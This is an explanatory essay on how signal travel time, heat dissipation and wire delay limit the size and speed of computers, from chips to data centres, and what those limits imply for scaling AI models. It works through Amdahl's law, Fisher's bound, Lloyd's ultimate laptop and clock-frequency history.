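# The trade-off between speed and size in computing hardware, and whether it limits AI

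## What the trade-off is and why it is disputed

The parts of a computer send each other signals, which cannot travel faster than light. In a larger machine, the signals have further to travel and take longer to arrive. Designers can either accept that work involving the whole machine will be slower, or let the parts work for longer on the data they already hold. Engineers face this choice whenever they lay out a chip or a data centre. It also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because developers have made AI systems more capable largely by making them bigger, and it is not obvious that a system can keep growing and still work quickly.

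A signal can travel only a short distance in one clock cycle, the time between ticks of the timing signal that paces a processor's circuits. At a clock frequency of 2 gigahertz (GHz), or 2 billion ticks a second, a cycle lasts half a nanosecond, and light in a vacuum travels 15 cm in that time. Most real links are slower. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a 2018 review of the limits to fast computing, Anders Sandberg puts optical fibre at about 70 percent of light speed and electric cables at 50 to 99 percent, so a signal in fibre travels about 10 cm per cycle. If an answer has to come back before the next tick, the distance halves.

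The thin wires inside a chip carry signals far more slowly than fibre does, because their resistance delays the change of voltage at the far end. According to *Limitations of performance of Exascale Applications and supercomputers they are running on* (2018), a signal cannot cross a modern chip within one clock period, and in a supercomputer the size of a stadium the delay can reach several hundred periods. The claim about chips depends on the wires being slow, since light would cross a 3 cm chip five times in one clock period at 2 GHz.

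### Steps that have to wait

Most of the terms engineers use here have close equivalents in a restaurant kitchen. Clock frequency corresponds to the rate at which a cook's knife goes up and down, which is the pace of the smallest action and a poor guide to when dinner will arrive. Latency is the time between requesting something and getting it, such as the thirty minutes a van needs to bring more cream after the kitchen runs out. Bandwidth is the number of crates the van can deliver per hour, so a bigger van raises bandwidth without changing latency. Throughput is the number of dinners that leave the kitchen in an evening, with all the cooks working side by side.

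Some of the work cannot be done in parallel. A sauce needs stock, which must simmer for three hours and then reduce for another hour. Reducing the stock is a dependent step, meaning it cannot start until an earlier step has produced its result. If no other chain of steps on the menu takes longer than these four hours, this one is the critical path, and it sets the earliest time the whole meal can be ready. Twenty extra cooks would raise throughput but would not make that time any earlier. They would also need a larger kitchen with a longer walk to the cold store, which would delay dinner for every trip on the critical path.

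Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the point about processors in 1967. If p is the share of a job that processors can divide among themselves, and N is the number of processors, then Amdahl's law gives

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If 95 percent of a job divides perfectly, a hundred processors finish it 16.8 times as fast as one, and a thousand finish it 19.6 times as fast. No number of processors can do better than 20 times, because the other 5 percent takes as long as before. Sandberg describes the same limit using the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. Extra processors save time if the path grows more slowly than the total amount of work, but no amount of hardware removes the minimum time set by the path's length. A better algorithm can sometimes shorten the path.

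The law optimistically assumes that processors exchange results instantly, which was a fair simplification in the 1960s. *Limitations of performance of Exascale Applications* argues that computing has since become so fast relative to signalling that designers can no longer ignore travel time, though in 2018 it was not yet the largest source of loss. Once travel time is counted, the speedup can peak and then fall as the machine grows, rather than level off, because each added processor saves less time than the last and makes the machine a little larger, so signals have farther to travel.

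### The delay ratio

To compare machines of very different sizes one needs the delay measured against the pace of the work. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a study of how large a thinking machine the laws of physics would permit, defined a ratio for this purpose:

S = length / (signal speed × step time)

The length is the length of the system, and the step time is one clock cycle or some other characteristic step. A signal crosses the system within one step when S is well below 1, and takes 1,000 steps to cross it when S is 1,000.

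For the human brain, Sandberg used a length of 0.1 m, a signal speed of 100 m/s and a step of one millisecond, which gives an S of 1. He estimated S at between 0.01 and 0.001 for a 1999 microprocessor, adding that the problem was growing, and at about 3 for the Internet. With his Internet length of 1,000 km and signals near light speed, S is 3 only if one step lasts about a millisecond, which is reasonable for a nerve cell but very long for a processor. If the step were a processor's clock cycle, S for the same network would exceed a million. The ratio therefore depends on the choice of step, which the formula leaves open, and much of the disagreement about speed and size results from that choice.

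The table below gives S for four systems, using two different steps. The signal speed is 200,000 km/s throughout, roughly that of fibre. The short step is one cycle of the 2 GHz clock. The long step is one layer of a large language model, which is one of the successive stages of arithmetic the model applies to its data. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from the chip company NVIDIA, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) calculated that 128 current chips working together could run Meta's Llama 3 405B for one user at up to 776 tokens (units of text about as long as a short word) per second, or 1.3 milliseconds per token. The model has 126 layers, so each takes about 10 microseconds (µs), or 20,000 clock cycles.

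| System | Length | Crossing time | S with one clock cycle as the step | S with one model layer as the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 3 cm | 0.15 ns | 0.3 | 0.000015 |
| Rack | 2 m | 10 ns | 20 | 0.001 |
| Building | 300 m | 1.5 µs | 3,000 | 0.15 |
| Earth, halfway round | 20,000 km | 0.1 s | 200 million | 10,000 |

A single rack is already too big to work in unison if the step is a clock cycle. If the step is a layer, a whole building can work in unison, and only the Earth is too big of the sizes considered. Steps can also be longer than a layer. If each site had 100 seconds of work to do before it needed anything from the others, S for the whole Earth would be 0.001.

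These figures include only signal travel time. The value for the chip is too low because signals travel much more slowly through on-chip wires than through fibre. Between chips, the equipment adds more delay than the distance does. Davies and colleagues assume 1.5 µs for each synchronization among more than 16 chips, which is the wait until all of them have exchanged the results needed for the next step. A signal could travel through 300 m of fibre in that time, though the chips might be only a few metres apart. With three synchronizations per layer, waiting takes up 4.5 of the 10 µs. A low S therefore shows that light speed is not the obstacle, but delay from other sources can still be significant.

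Whether many processors spread through a large building can beat a single one depends on how long each step of the work takes. Sandberg's example of work that divides well is adding a list of numbers. One processor has to add them one by one, but many processors can add them in pairs, then add the pair totals in pairs, and so on. For 1,024 numbers, the single processor needs 1,023 additions in a row, while the many processors need ten rounds. If the processors are spread through the 300 m building and one addition takes one clock cycle, the single processor finishes in about half a microsecond, before a signal could cross the building, so the others don't help. If each "addition" is instead a job of 10 µs, the single processor needs 10.2 milliseconds, while the many processors need at most 0.115 milliseconds for their ten rounds, including signal travel, which makes them nearly 90 times faster.

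Engineers disagree about what this means for real designs. In a thread under a 2024 post by Ege Erdil on the forum LessWrong, one participant proposed building an AI system with separate circuitry for every connection in its network and running it a million times faster than a brain. Another calculated that a chip with enough circuitry for a brain-sized network would cover about 2 square kilometres, and that the speed of light would limit a single clock across it to about 300 kilohertz, several thousand times slower than the clock of an ordinary processor. The reply was that nobody would use a single clock. Chips already have several clock domains, regions that each keep their own time, so every region could run at full speed while messages between regions took more ticks to arrive. This is correct, and it would keep the clock frequency high, but a calculation in which each region has to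 wait for the previous one's message would still be slow. The participant who had raised the objection also replied that the effect on the time per token would be similar.

A machine with a large S can still work, but a large S forces a choice about how it works. Sandberg observed that a mind with widely scattered parts would have to slow down to keep them in step, unless it had a modular structure in which local parts did most of the work quickly and a slower level coordinated them. He thought the human brain already worked this way and that much larger minds could too. In *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*, Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026) apply the same choice to an extreme case: hypothetical machine intelligences that draw power from the surroundings of giant black holes, where a message between parts might take anything from days to years. They suggest that latency could matter more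 than the power supply in determining whether such a system is one mind or a loose federation of smaller ones. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) has a similar thought experiment about a system the size of a galaxy. The physics in both is sound, but neither provides a size limit for a data centre, because the steps that matter there last microseconds or seconds and the distances are metres or kilometres.

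### Three answers

On one view, faster minds must be smaller, so speed competes with complexity. Sandberg wrote in 1999 that as systems become faster, they have to shrink to avoid excessive delays, until they reach the limits on how densely matter can store and process information. Tim Dettmers, a specialist in running deep learning on many processors at once, was more pessimistic in an undated forum comment. He argued that because the speed of light is fixed and networks scale badly, a cluster has a maximum size beyond which it loses processing power. He expected this and other physical limits to prevent conventional computers from ever reaching human-level intelligence. That forecast does not follow from Sandberg's premise alone, because it also assumes that the maximum useful size is low.

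Others accept the physics but think the limit is too distant to matter in practice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that because optical signals travel millions of times faster than nerve impulses, a machine could be vastly larger than a brain and still function as a single unit (the passage is reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*). *llms can be faster* makes the related point that no law of nature ties a machine with human-level abilities to human speed. Both arguments compare machines with brains, but a machine that far outperforms a brain can still be limited by its own delays. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) raises a separate doubt. It accepts that the physical limits on electronic machines are probably far above those on brains, but finds little reason to assume the same of any limits that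 arise from the complexity of intelligence itself.

The remaining position is that clock speed is the wrong measure. Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, pointed out that a graphics processor completes no useful piece of an AI model's work in a single nanosecond tick, so comparing its clock with a nerve cell's firing rate reveals little about which of them thinks faster. He preferred to measure throughput, the total arithmetic done per second, and, for a single line of thought, the time per token. Throughput can be high while a single line of thought remains slow. A thousand copies of a model that each write 50 tokens per second produce 50,000 tokens per second in total, but a problem that needs a chain of a million tokens, each dependent on the one before, still takes more than five and a half hours.

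## What physics allows: signal speed, heat and the shape of a computer

Many jobs, unlike a chain of dependent tokens, contain work that processors can share. If such a job divided perfectly and processors cost nothing, Amdahl's law would allow any speedup, but the travel time of signals would still limit how fast the job could run.

### The most that sharing can gain

Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, takes the limit from a four-page paper that Fisher published in 1988. The idea behind it fits in a few lines. Suppose an answer has to appear at one place after a time t, counted in processor steps. A processor can contribute only if its signal arrives by then, so it must lie within a distance proportional to t. In a flat machine the number of processors within that distance grows as t^2, in a solid one as t^3, and in d dimensions as t^d. Each of them has time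 for at most t steps. The total work that can go into the answer is therefore of the order of t^d × t, or t^(d+1). If the best method on a single processor needs T steps, then

t ≥ constant × T^(1/(d+1))

If a single processor needs at least T steps for a task, a parallel machine must do at least T steps in total, because a single processor could simulate it by carrying out every processor's steps in turn. The minimum time therefore grows as the cube root of T for a flat machine and the fourth root for a solid one.

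The table shows this for a job of 10^24 steps. It assumes a 2 GHz clock, one step per cycle, and processors 15 cm apart, the distance light travels in one cycle.

| Machine | Useful processors | Minimum steps | Minimum time | Distance light covers in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One processor | 1 | 10^24 | 16 million years | – |
| Flat | 10^16 | 10^8 | 0.05 s | 15,000 km |
| Solid | 10^18 | 10^6 | 0.5 ms | 150 km |

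The gains are enormous until the solid machine has its 10^18 processors, but any more would be too far away to help. This conflicts with Gustafson's law, a 1988 reply to Amdahl, which holds that the time need not grow if the number of processors grows along with the job. Under Fisher's bound, a job 10,000 times bigger takes a solid machine at least ten times as long, however many processors it has.

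Adding numbers in pairs, the earlier example of work that divides well, takes only 80 rounds for 10^24 numbers. But if every number has its own processor, a solid machine is 10^8 processors wide, and signals in the last rounds need around 10^8 steps to cross it. It is much faster to have 10^18 processors each add a million numbers, then combine the totals across a machine only 10^6 processors wide. That takes a few million steps, which is close to the minimum. The best machine for this job has a millionth of the processors it could in principle use, and they spend about as long working alone as waiting for signals.

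The bound assumes an unlimited number of processors, each of finite size, and ignores constant factors, power and heat. The constant factors can be large. With processors 1.5 mm apart, the solid machine's minimum drops from half a millisecond to 16 microseconds, although the fourth-root scaling remains. The derivation also assumes that every step contributes to a single answer, so Markov names web search, where a million searches can run separately, as an exception. He still considers the bound one of the few reasonably tight limits on computation, since most limits from basic physics are so loose that no practical computer comes near them.

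It also estimates how much stacking circuits in layers can speed up computation. Going from a flat machine to a three-dimensional one reduces a time t to t^(3/4), which turns 10^8 steps into 10^6. Markov calls this speedup significant but not dramatic. It requires the number of layers to keep growing with the machine, so a chip with two or three layers still counts as flat. A chip like that has other advantages, such as faster connections to memory.

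### Making the machine smaller

If distance causes the delay, making the machine smaller should reduce it. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) takes this idea to its limit with an imaginary "ultimate laptop", which has one kilogram of matter in one litre and devotes all its energy to computing. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for any system to change from one distinguishable state to another, and that time is inversely proportional to the system's energy. One kilogram can therefore perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the energy among parallel logic gates doesn't change this total, because a thousand gates with a thousandth of the energy each run at a thousandth of the speed.

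Memory has a separate limit, because matter with a given energy and volume has a finite number of distinguishable states. The ultimate laptop can hold about 2 × 10^31 bits, and each can flip more than 10^19 times a second. Lloyd's measure of how parallel a computer is amounts to the delay ratio S, with one bit flip as the step. Light crosses the laptop in a third of a nanosecond, so S is about 10^10.

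Compressing the machine shortens the time a signal takes to cross it, but also reduces its memory, since a smaller volume with the same energy has fewer distinguishable states. The total number of operations per second stays the same, so each remaining bit flips faster, which undoes most of the gain. In Lloyd's formula for hot matter, memory and flip time both shrink as the three-quarter power of the machine's width, so S shrinks only as the fourth root of the width. Making S ten times smaller would require a machine 10,000 times narrower, with 99.9 percent less memory.

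Only a black hole has an S below 1. A one-kilogram black hole has a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 m, and a signal can go round it in about a fifth of the time a bit takes to flip. Every bit can therefore communicate with every other within a single operation, which makes the computation wholly serial. The black hole would perform as many operations per second as the litre-sized laptop, on 3.8 × 10^16 bits, or about 5 petabytes, but it would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds. Physicists do not know whether it could compute anything, because that depends on a theory of quantum gravity they do not have.

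Nobody will build either machine, but the conflict between a low S and a large memory also appears in less exotic matter. Lloyd considers a computer that stores a bit on each atomic nucleus and performs up to 10^15 operations per bit per second. If it were 10 cm wide, its S would be about 300,000. Physics therefore allows a laptop-sized computer to be far more parallel, relative to the speed of its operations, than today's supercomputer halls.

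Heat becomes a problem long before a computer reaches any of these limits. Even if the ultimate laptop made only one error in every 10^10 operations, correcting the errors would require it to take in energy and expel heat at 4 × 10^26 watts, about the output of the Sun, through a surface of 100 square centimetres.

### Volume makes heat and surface removes it

A computer produces heat throughout its volume and loses it through its surface. Doubling the width multiplies the volume by eight and the surface by four, so each square metre of surface has twice as much heat to carry away. Sandberg's 1999 study gives the resulting size limit for a solid sphere that cools only by radiating:

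largest radius = 3σT^4 / P

Here P is the heat produced per cubic metre, T is the highest temperature the material can bear, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates a surface's temperature to the heat it radiates. At 1,000 kelvin, roughly where molecular machinery would fail, the largest radius is 170 km divided by P in watts per cubic metre. A sphere producing one watt per cubic metre could be as big as an asteroid. At a kilowatt per cubic metre, the output of a small room heater, the limit is 170 m, and at a megawatt it is 17 cm. If the material can bear only 600 kelvin, these limits fall by a factor of nearly eight. Sandberg points out that a plain sphere is the worst shape for shedding heat, and that coolant flowing to separate radiators would do much better. But the pipes take up room and lengthen the path of signals that have to go round them.

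*Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) proves how a machine's sustained rate of computing can grow with its size. The result depends on whether the machine discards information. Ordinary computers do so all the time. For example, if a logic gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, an output of 0 is not enough to work out what the inputs were. Each discarded bit releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat at room temperature, and present computers release something like 100 million times that minimum. The heat has to leave through the machine's surface, and the power has to enter through it. Folding the surface to enlarge it helps only up to a point, because heat from the folds still has to pass through the smooth envelope around the whole machine. The sustained rate of an ordinary computer therefore grows only in proportion to its surface area.

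A builder can deal with this in two ways. The first is to run only as many processors as would fit in a thin shell, all at full speed, and leave the rest of the volume for memory or empty space. S then grows with the width as usual. The second is to fill the volume with processors and slow them all down. A machine ten times as wide then needs steps ten times as long. Signals also take ten times as long to cross it, so S does not change, and the larger machine is as easy to keep in step as the smaller one.

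A reversible computer, one that could run every step backwards, discards no information and so avoids the minimum heat for each bit discarded. It still gives off heat because it has to work against thermal noise, but the heat per step is proportional to the speed at which the steps run. If N parts each take f steps per second, their total heat output is proportional to N × f^2, and this cannot grow faster than the computer's surface area A. If N is proportional to the volume V, the greatest possible f is proportional to √(A/V), and the total rate N × f is proportional to √(AV). Earley proves that no design, quantum or classical, can scale better than this, which confirms and extends an earlier result by Frank.

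If a machine were made 100 times as wide, its total rate could rise 100,000-fold if it were reversible and 10,000-fold if it were ordinary. Each part of the reversible machine would run at a tenth of its former speed. So even the most energy-efficient computer that thermodynamics permits has to slow its parts as it grows, even ignoring message delays. The proof covers the number of steps taken and leaves the problem of coordinating them to a sequel. It also gives no reason to expect such machines soon. In 2014 Markov knew of reversible circuits that, at 4 kelvin, produced less heat than the minimum for ordinary circuits, but he thought they apparently did not scale to large sizes.

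At astronomical sizes, gravity limits how large a computer can be. Sandberg calculates that a solid diamond sphere collapses under its own weight at a radius of about 9,760 km, somewhat larger than the Earth. Halving its density would double the possible radius and quadruple the mass, allowing more computing power but lengthening delays. Heat can be a looser limit than gravity at this scale. Sandberg also considers a reversible machine that uses energy only to correct errors. With 10^18 bits per cubic metre and one random error per bit every 12 days, his formula permits a radius of about 480 million km at room temperature, which is about three times the distance from the Earth to the Sun and far larger than gravity would allow. For still larger machines, Earley derives stricter limits, because the builder has to spread the matter ever more thinly to keep it from collapsing into a black hole.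 Eventually the rate of computation grows only in proportion to the radius.

A computer is easiest to cool when it is spread out in a thin layer, because every part is then near a surface, but signals arrive soonest when the parts form a compact solid. Flattening the machine to cool it therefore replaces Fisher's fourth root with the less favourable cube root.

### Keeping processors busy during the wait

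A processor waiting for data from a distant memory can switch to another task instead of sitting idle. If it has enough tasks, one is always ready to run. Engineers call this latency hiding. Each task still takes as long as before, but throughput stays high.

*Parametric Estimation of the Ultimate Size of Hypercomputers* (Zinoviev, 2011) estimates how many tasks each processor needs to stay busy. It considers a hypothetical machine of 50,000 processors running at 20 GHz, which together perform 10^15 operations per second. The processors sit on the surface of a sphere, with the wires between them inside. The sphere would have to be at least 4.9 m across to get rid of the heat and at least 9.8 m across to hold the wires, so the wiring sets the size. With signals in copper travelling at 30 percent of light speed, each processor would need about 70,000 tasks.

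That figure depends on pessimistic assumptions. The programs fetch data from random places in memory and keep no nearby copies of what they use often. The formula also assumes that each message crosses the full width of the machine at every one of the network's 16 stages, both going out and coming back. If the message crossed the machine only once in each direction, about 4,400 tasks would be enough. Zinoviev also considered replacing the wires with beams of light through open space, which might shrink the sphere to 3.3 m, though he had to guess how much power the light sources would use. His formula then gives about 7,000 tasks.

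How the required number of tasks scales is more reliable than the number itself. The total number of tasks in progress must equal the operations per second multiplied by the delay, which is 3.5 billion in the original example. Using slower processors does not reduce this total. Markov notes that practical clock frequencies stayed at 3 to 4 GHz when the industry had forecast 10 GHz. At 4 GHz, the same performance would take 250,000 processors with 14,000 tasks each, which is again 3.5 billion. A more powerful machine needs more tasks because it performs more operations per second and is also wider, which lengthens the delay. In Zinoviev's model, quadrupling the performance doubles the width and multiplies the required number of tasks by eight.

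He concluded that very fast computing must be massively parallel, and doubted that general-purpose programs with random memory access could use such a machine. Programs that mostly work on nearby data can use it, since they seldom wait for a message from the far side of the machine. A single long chain of reasoning cannot take advantage of the parallelism, because only one of its steps is ready to run at any moment.

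### A supercomputer as a continuous medium

In *Supercomputers as a Continuous Medium*, Karp, Jansson and colleagues (2024) tried to work out which kinds of program are limited by signal delay, without modelling every chip and cable. They treated a supercomputer as a uniform substance, with a fixed amount of computing power, memory and memory bandwidth per unit of volume or area, and with messages moving through it at a fixed speed. The time for a job is then the sum of the times needed to move the data in from outside memory, do the arithmetic, and carry messages across the region in use. The first two shrink as the region grows and the third increases, so each job runs fastest on a region of a certain size. If the machine is larger than that, the model leaves the rest of it idle.

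They applied this to three standard calculations. The conjugate gradient method solves large systems of equations by repeatedly improving a guess, and each round needs a sum over the whole machine. The fast Fourier transform breaks a signal into its frequencies, and every output depends on every input. Message travel time soon limits both, even at the speed of light. Matrix multiplication is the exception, because each number in the result depends on only one row and one column of the inputs, and the arithmetic grows much faster than the amount of data. This matters for AI because most of the arithmetic in a large language model is matrix multiplication.

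The team also imagined a flat computer made entirely of NVIDIA A100 chips laid edge to edge, and compared it with one whose computing power, memory and bandwidth were a billion times as dense. For the conjugate gradient method and the Fourier transform, the denser computer was not much more than 1,000 times as fast. A simplified version of the model shows why. If W is the number of operations, k the operations per second per square metre, a the area in use and c the signal speed, then

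time ≈ W / (k × a) + √a / c

With the best choice of a, the time is proportional to the cube root of W / (k × c^2). Making k a billion times larger therefore makes the job 1,000 times faster. Fisher derived the same cube-root dependence on W for a flat machine by a different route.

Karp and colleagues describe their results as best cases, and a comparison with real machines supports this. For conjugate gradients, their model predicts 73 thousand trillion operations per second on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku and 62 thousand trillion on the American machine Frontier. On a related benchmark, the machines reach 16 and 14 thousand trillion. The model gets the ratio between the two machines about right but overestimates both speeds by a factor of four to five, partly because it leaves out some of the work the benchmark includes. For these machines, the team also had to replace light speed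 with a slower signal speed. Networks of this kind take about a microsecond to deliver a message, which the team represented as a signal speed of a million metres per second, 300 times slower than light. The figure is rough, and they say choosing the distance and speed is the hardest part of fitting the model to a real system.

### What faster switching would buy

In a 2018 review, Sandberg is more hopeful about speed. Ordinary matter can switch at most about 10^15 times a second, because beyond that each switch involves more energy than the chemical bonds that hold the material together. Present computers are about 100,000 times slower, which seems to leave a lot of room for improvement. Sandberg sees almost no room for faster communication, since signals already travel at close to the speed of light.

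Together, these two facts make the delay problem worse. If switching becomes 100,000 times faster and signals do not, S rises 100,000-fold for a machine of the same size. With one clock cycle as the step, a 3 cm chip would go from an S of 0.3 to 30,000, ten times the value for a 300 m building today. Sandberg acknowledges that light travels only 300 nanometres in a femtosecond, so a machine that switches that fast has to be very small for its parts to stay synchronised.

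A very small computer also has very little memory. A cube of diamond 300 nanometres wide contains about 5 billion atoms. At one bit per atom, which Sandberg suggests is the likely limit for molecular systems, it could hold 0.6 gigabytes. The 405 billion numbers that make up Llama 3 405B need 405 gigabytes at one byte each. A machine that held such a model and switched every femtosecond would be too large to keep all its parts synchronised. It would also be hard to cool. In Sandberg's 1999 study, a molecular computer with 10^12 bits per cubic centimetre, switching 10^15 times a second, gives off 2.8 megawatts per cubic centimetre even if each switch releases only the minimum heat, and promptly vaporises.

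If heat were no obstacle, faster switching would speed up a calculation that fits on one small processor by the full factor of 100,000. A job spread over the best possible parallel machine would gain much less. With the step time τ and the signal speed c restored, and the processors kept the same distance apart, Fisher's argument gives a minimum time proportional to (T × τ / c^d)^(1/(d+1)). Cutting τ by a factor of 100,000 then makes the job 46 times faster on a flat machine and 18 times faster on a solid one. Packing the processors more closely would increase these gains.

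The same formula suggests that Sandberg was too quick to dismiss communication. His claim is true of light in a fibre but not of messages in a supercomputer, which effectively move 300 times more slowly on Karp and colleagues' rough figure. Closing that gap would make the job about 45 times faster on a flat machine and 72 times faster on a solid one. Better networks could speed up large jobs whose parts depend on each other at least as much as all the remaining possible gains in switching speed.

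On jobs that divide well, present machines are far slower than Fisher's limit allows. At 30 trillion operations per second each, 100,000 A100 chips would need about four days for 10^24 operations, whereas the limit is a fraction of a second. Distance matters more when the chips have to stop repeatedly to exchange results. Even so, if each exchange took only the 1.5 microseconds a signal needs to cross a 300 m building, about 220 billion exchanges, one after another, would be needed to add another four days.

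## Inside one chip: wires, clocks and heat

Signals inside a chip travel at about a twentieth of the speed of light, because a thin wire has to charge up before the voltage at its far end changes. The estimates so far have mostly used speeds at or near the speed of light.

Two properties of the wire set the delay. Its resistance slows the flow of charge, and its capacitance determines how much charge a change of voltage requires. Both grow in proportion to the wire's length, and the delay is proportional to their product, so a wire twice as long takes four times as long to carry a signal. Boyle (2017), in *Machines and Algorithms*, works this out for a round wire of length L and radius r. The resistance is proportional to L/r^2 and the capacitance roughly to L, which gives

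delay ∝ L^2 / r^2

A wire's delay depends only on its proportions, so halving every dimension of a circuit makes the transistors faster but not the wires. Chipmakers have sped up wires by replacing aluminium with copper and using insulators that reduce the capacitance. Even so, in a component of IBM's BlueGene/Q supercomputer that Boyle helped design, wires accounted for about half the delay on the slowest path and transistors for the other half.

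On a short wire, the transistor that drives the signal can affect the delay more than the wire's resistance does. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Wires* (2005), a signal takes 591 picoseconds (ps, trillionths of a second) to get through a small driver and 1 mm of fine wire. The wire's resistance accounts for only about 36 ps of this. A stronger transistor would shorten the rest but not the 36 ps, which grows roughly with the square of the wire's length.

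### A signal crossing a 3 cm chip

In 2000, Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues, in *Clock Rate versus IPC*, estimated the properties of wires up to the 35-nanometre manufacturing generation, which the industry expected in 2014. (Chipmakers name each generation after a length, originally that of its smallest features.) The long wires in the top layer of such a chip would have a resistance of 714 ohms and a capacitance of 0.317 picofarads per millimetre. The delay of a bare wire is about half the product of its resistance and capacitance, so

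delay ≈ 113 ps × (length in mm)^2

For a 30 mm wire, this delay is 102 nanoseconds, about a thousand times as long as light would take to travel that distance. To shorten the delay, designers cut the wire into segments and put repeaters, which are small amplifying circuits, between them. If a wire is cut into ten equal segments, each has a hundredth of the original delay, so all ten together take a tenth of the original time, plus the time the repeaters need. The signal travels fastest when each segment takes about as long as one repeater. The best segment length is the same however long the whole wire is, so the total delay grows only in proportion to the distance.

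With repeaters in the best positions, Agarwal and colleagues' model gives 390 ps for 5 mm, or 78 ps per millimetre.

| Distance | Bare wire | Wire with repeaters | Light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 0.11 ns | 0.08 ns | 0.003 ns |
| 10 mm | 11 ns | 0.8 ns | 0.03 ns |
| 30 mm | 102 ns | 2.3 ns | 0.1 ns |

At 2 GHz, 2.3 nanoseconds is almost five clock cycles. The delay ratio S for a 3 cm chip is therefore about 5, compared with 0.3 for signals travelling at the speed of light in fibre.

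Ho, Mai and Horowitz reached similar figures with a separate model in *The Future of Wires* (2001). They expected the delay of a long wire with repeaters to rise from about 55 ps per millimetre in the chips of their day to about 80 ps per millimetre in 35-nanometre chips. The delay would grow by less than half over six generations, while transistors would become about five times as fast. They remarked that designers were often surprised by how little the wires would change.

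Repeaters also increase bandwidth, because a new signal can enter the wire as soon as the previous one has cleared the first segment. Ho and colleagues calculated that this increases bandwidth almost tenfold for wires that cross the whole chip.

The drawback of repeaters is that they use more power. In the fastest arrangement, they add 60 percent to the capacitance that has to be charged. Using fewer and smaller repeaters cuts the total capacitance by 30 percent and lengthens the delay by only 13 percent. According to Markov, repeaters made up 50 to 80 percent of the logic gates in high-performance chips in 2014, and wires and repeaters together consumed 30 to 60 percent of the energy.

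Thicker wires are faster too, but they take up more room. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, making the wires four times as wide and spacing them four times as far apart cuts the delay over 5 mm from 390 to 210 ps, but only a quarter as many fit. Chips therefore have many layers of wiring, with fine, slow wires at the bottom connecting neighbouring circuits and a few thick, fast ones at the top for long distances.

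### Why clocks stopped rising

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors and a clock of up to 740 kilohertz, according to *CPU DB* by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues. By late 2004 the company's Pentium 4 570J ran at 3.8 gigahertz, about 5,000 times as fast. *The Optimal Logic Depth Per Pipeline Stage is 6 to 8 FO4*, by Hrishikesh, Jouppi and colleagues, puts the growth in clock speed at nearly 40 percent a year over the decade before 2002. Half of that growth came from smaller transistors and half from deeper pipelines, which divide the handling of each instruction into more and shorter stages so that less has to happen between clock ticks.

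Then growth almost stopped. The power that a chip uses for switching is proportional to

capacitance × voltage^2 × frequency

For decades, chipmakers could raise the clock frequency because they also lowered capacitance and voltage. If a new generation shrinks every dimension by a factor of 1.4, twice as many transistors fit in the same area, and the capacitance of each falls by a factor of 1.4. If the voltage also falls by a factor of 1.4 and the frequency rises by the same factor, each transistor uses half as much power. The chip then runs faster but produces the same heat per square millimetre. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

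Whether shrinking transistors raises the heat per square millimetre depends on the voltage. If the voltage stays the same while everything else changes as before, each transistor uses as much power as its larger predecessor, and this heat doubles with every generation. If the frequency also stays the same, this heat still rises by 40 percent per generation.

The supply voltage stopped falling because transistors leak. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, which the supply has to exceed by a safe margin. Lowering the supply much further means lowering the threshold too, and a transistor with a low threshold lets current through even when it is off. Markov dates the breakdown of Dennard scaling to about 2004. In 2004 Intel abruptly cancelled a 4 GHz processor because it would have needed awkward cooling. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) names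 power as the main reason that clock speeds had almost stopped rising.

Semiconductor Engineering's *a decade at the ceiling* compares the 570J with the 4790K, an Intel desktop processor released ten years later. The newer chip has about 1.4 billion transistors, up from 125 million, but its top frequency of 4.4 GHz is only 16 percent higher. It is rated at 88 watts, down from 115. A forecast had predicted that such processors would run at around 30 GHz in 2010.

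Deepening pipelines would soon have stopped raising clock speeds anyway. Agarwal and colleagues measured clock cycles in standard gate delays, each the time a simple circuit takes to drive four copies of itself. Intel's processors went from 53 gate delays per cycle in 1992 to 15 in 2000. Adding two 64-bit numbers takes at least 5.5 gate delays, and with the overhead between stages, the team thought a cycle of fewer than eight might be impossible. Deeper pipelines could therefore have at most doubled the frequency again.

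### Heat and delay are different limits

A chip can have a fast clock even if its wires are slow, although people often blame the end of rising clock frequencies on the speed of signals. Designers can divide a wire with registers, small stores that hold a signal until the next clock tick, so that the signal covers one stretch per cycle. Ho and colleagues pointed out that high-performance chips already did this, and that wires across the chip would not limit the cycle time. In the Alpha 21264 processor, for instance, the integer unit consists of two clusters, and a result needs one extra cycle to get from one to the other.

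Better cooling would allow a faster clock, but a signal would take just as long to cross the chip. With the wires in the table, a 3 cm crossing takes 2.3 nanoseconds, which is 3.3 cycles at 1.41 GHz, 8.9 at 3.8 GHz and 23 at 10 GHz. The higher frequency would therefore do little to speed up a chain of dependent steps that each need data from the far side of the chip. Faster wires would shorten the crossing but make little difference to the heat from the transistors.

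The two limits affect each other. Repeaters reduce delay but use power, and packing circuits closer together shortens the wires but concentrates the heat.

Heat also explains why AI chips have slower clocks than desktop processors. NVIDIA's A100 runs at up to 1.41 GHz, and its successor, the H100, runs at 1.755 GHz according to a comment on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. For work that splits easily into parallel tasks, many slow circuits use less power than a few fast ones. Two cores at half the frequency can do as much work as one at full frequency, and the lower frequency lets them run at a lower voltage. If the voltage can fall by 20 percent, the two cores together use 2 × 0.5 × 0.8^2 = 0.64 times the single core's power.

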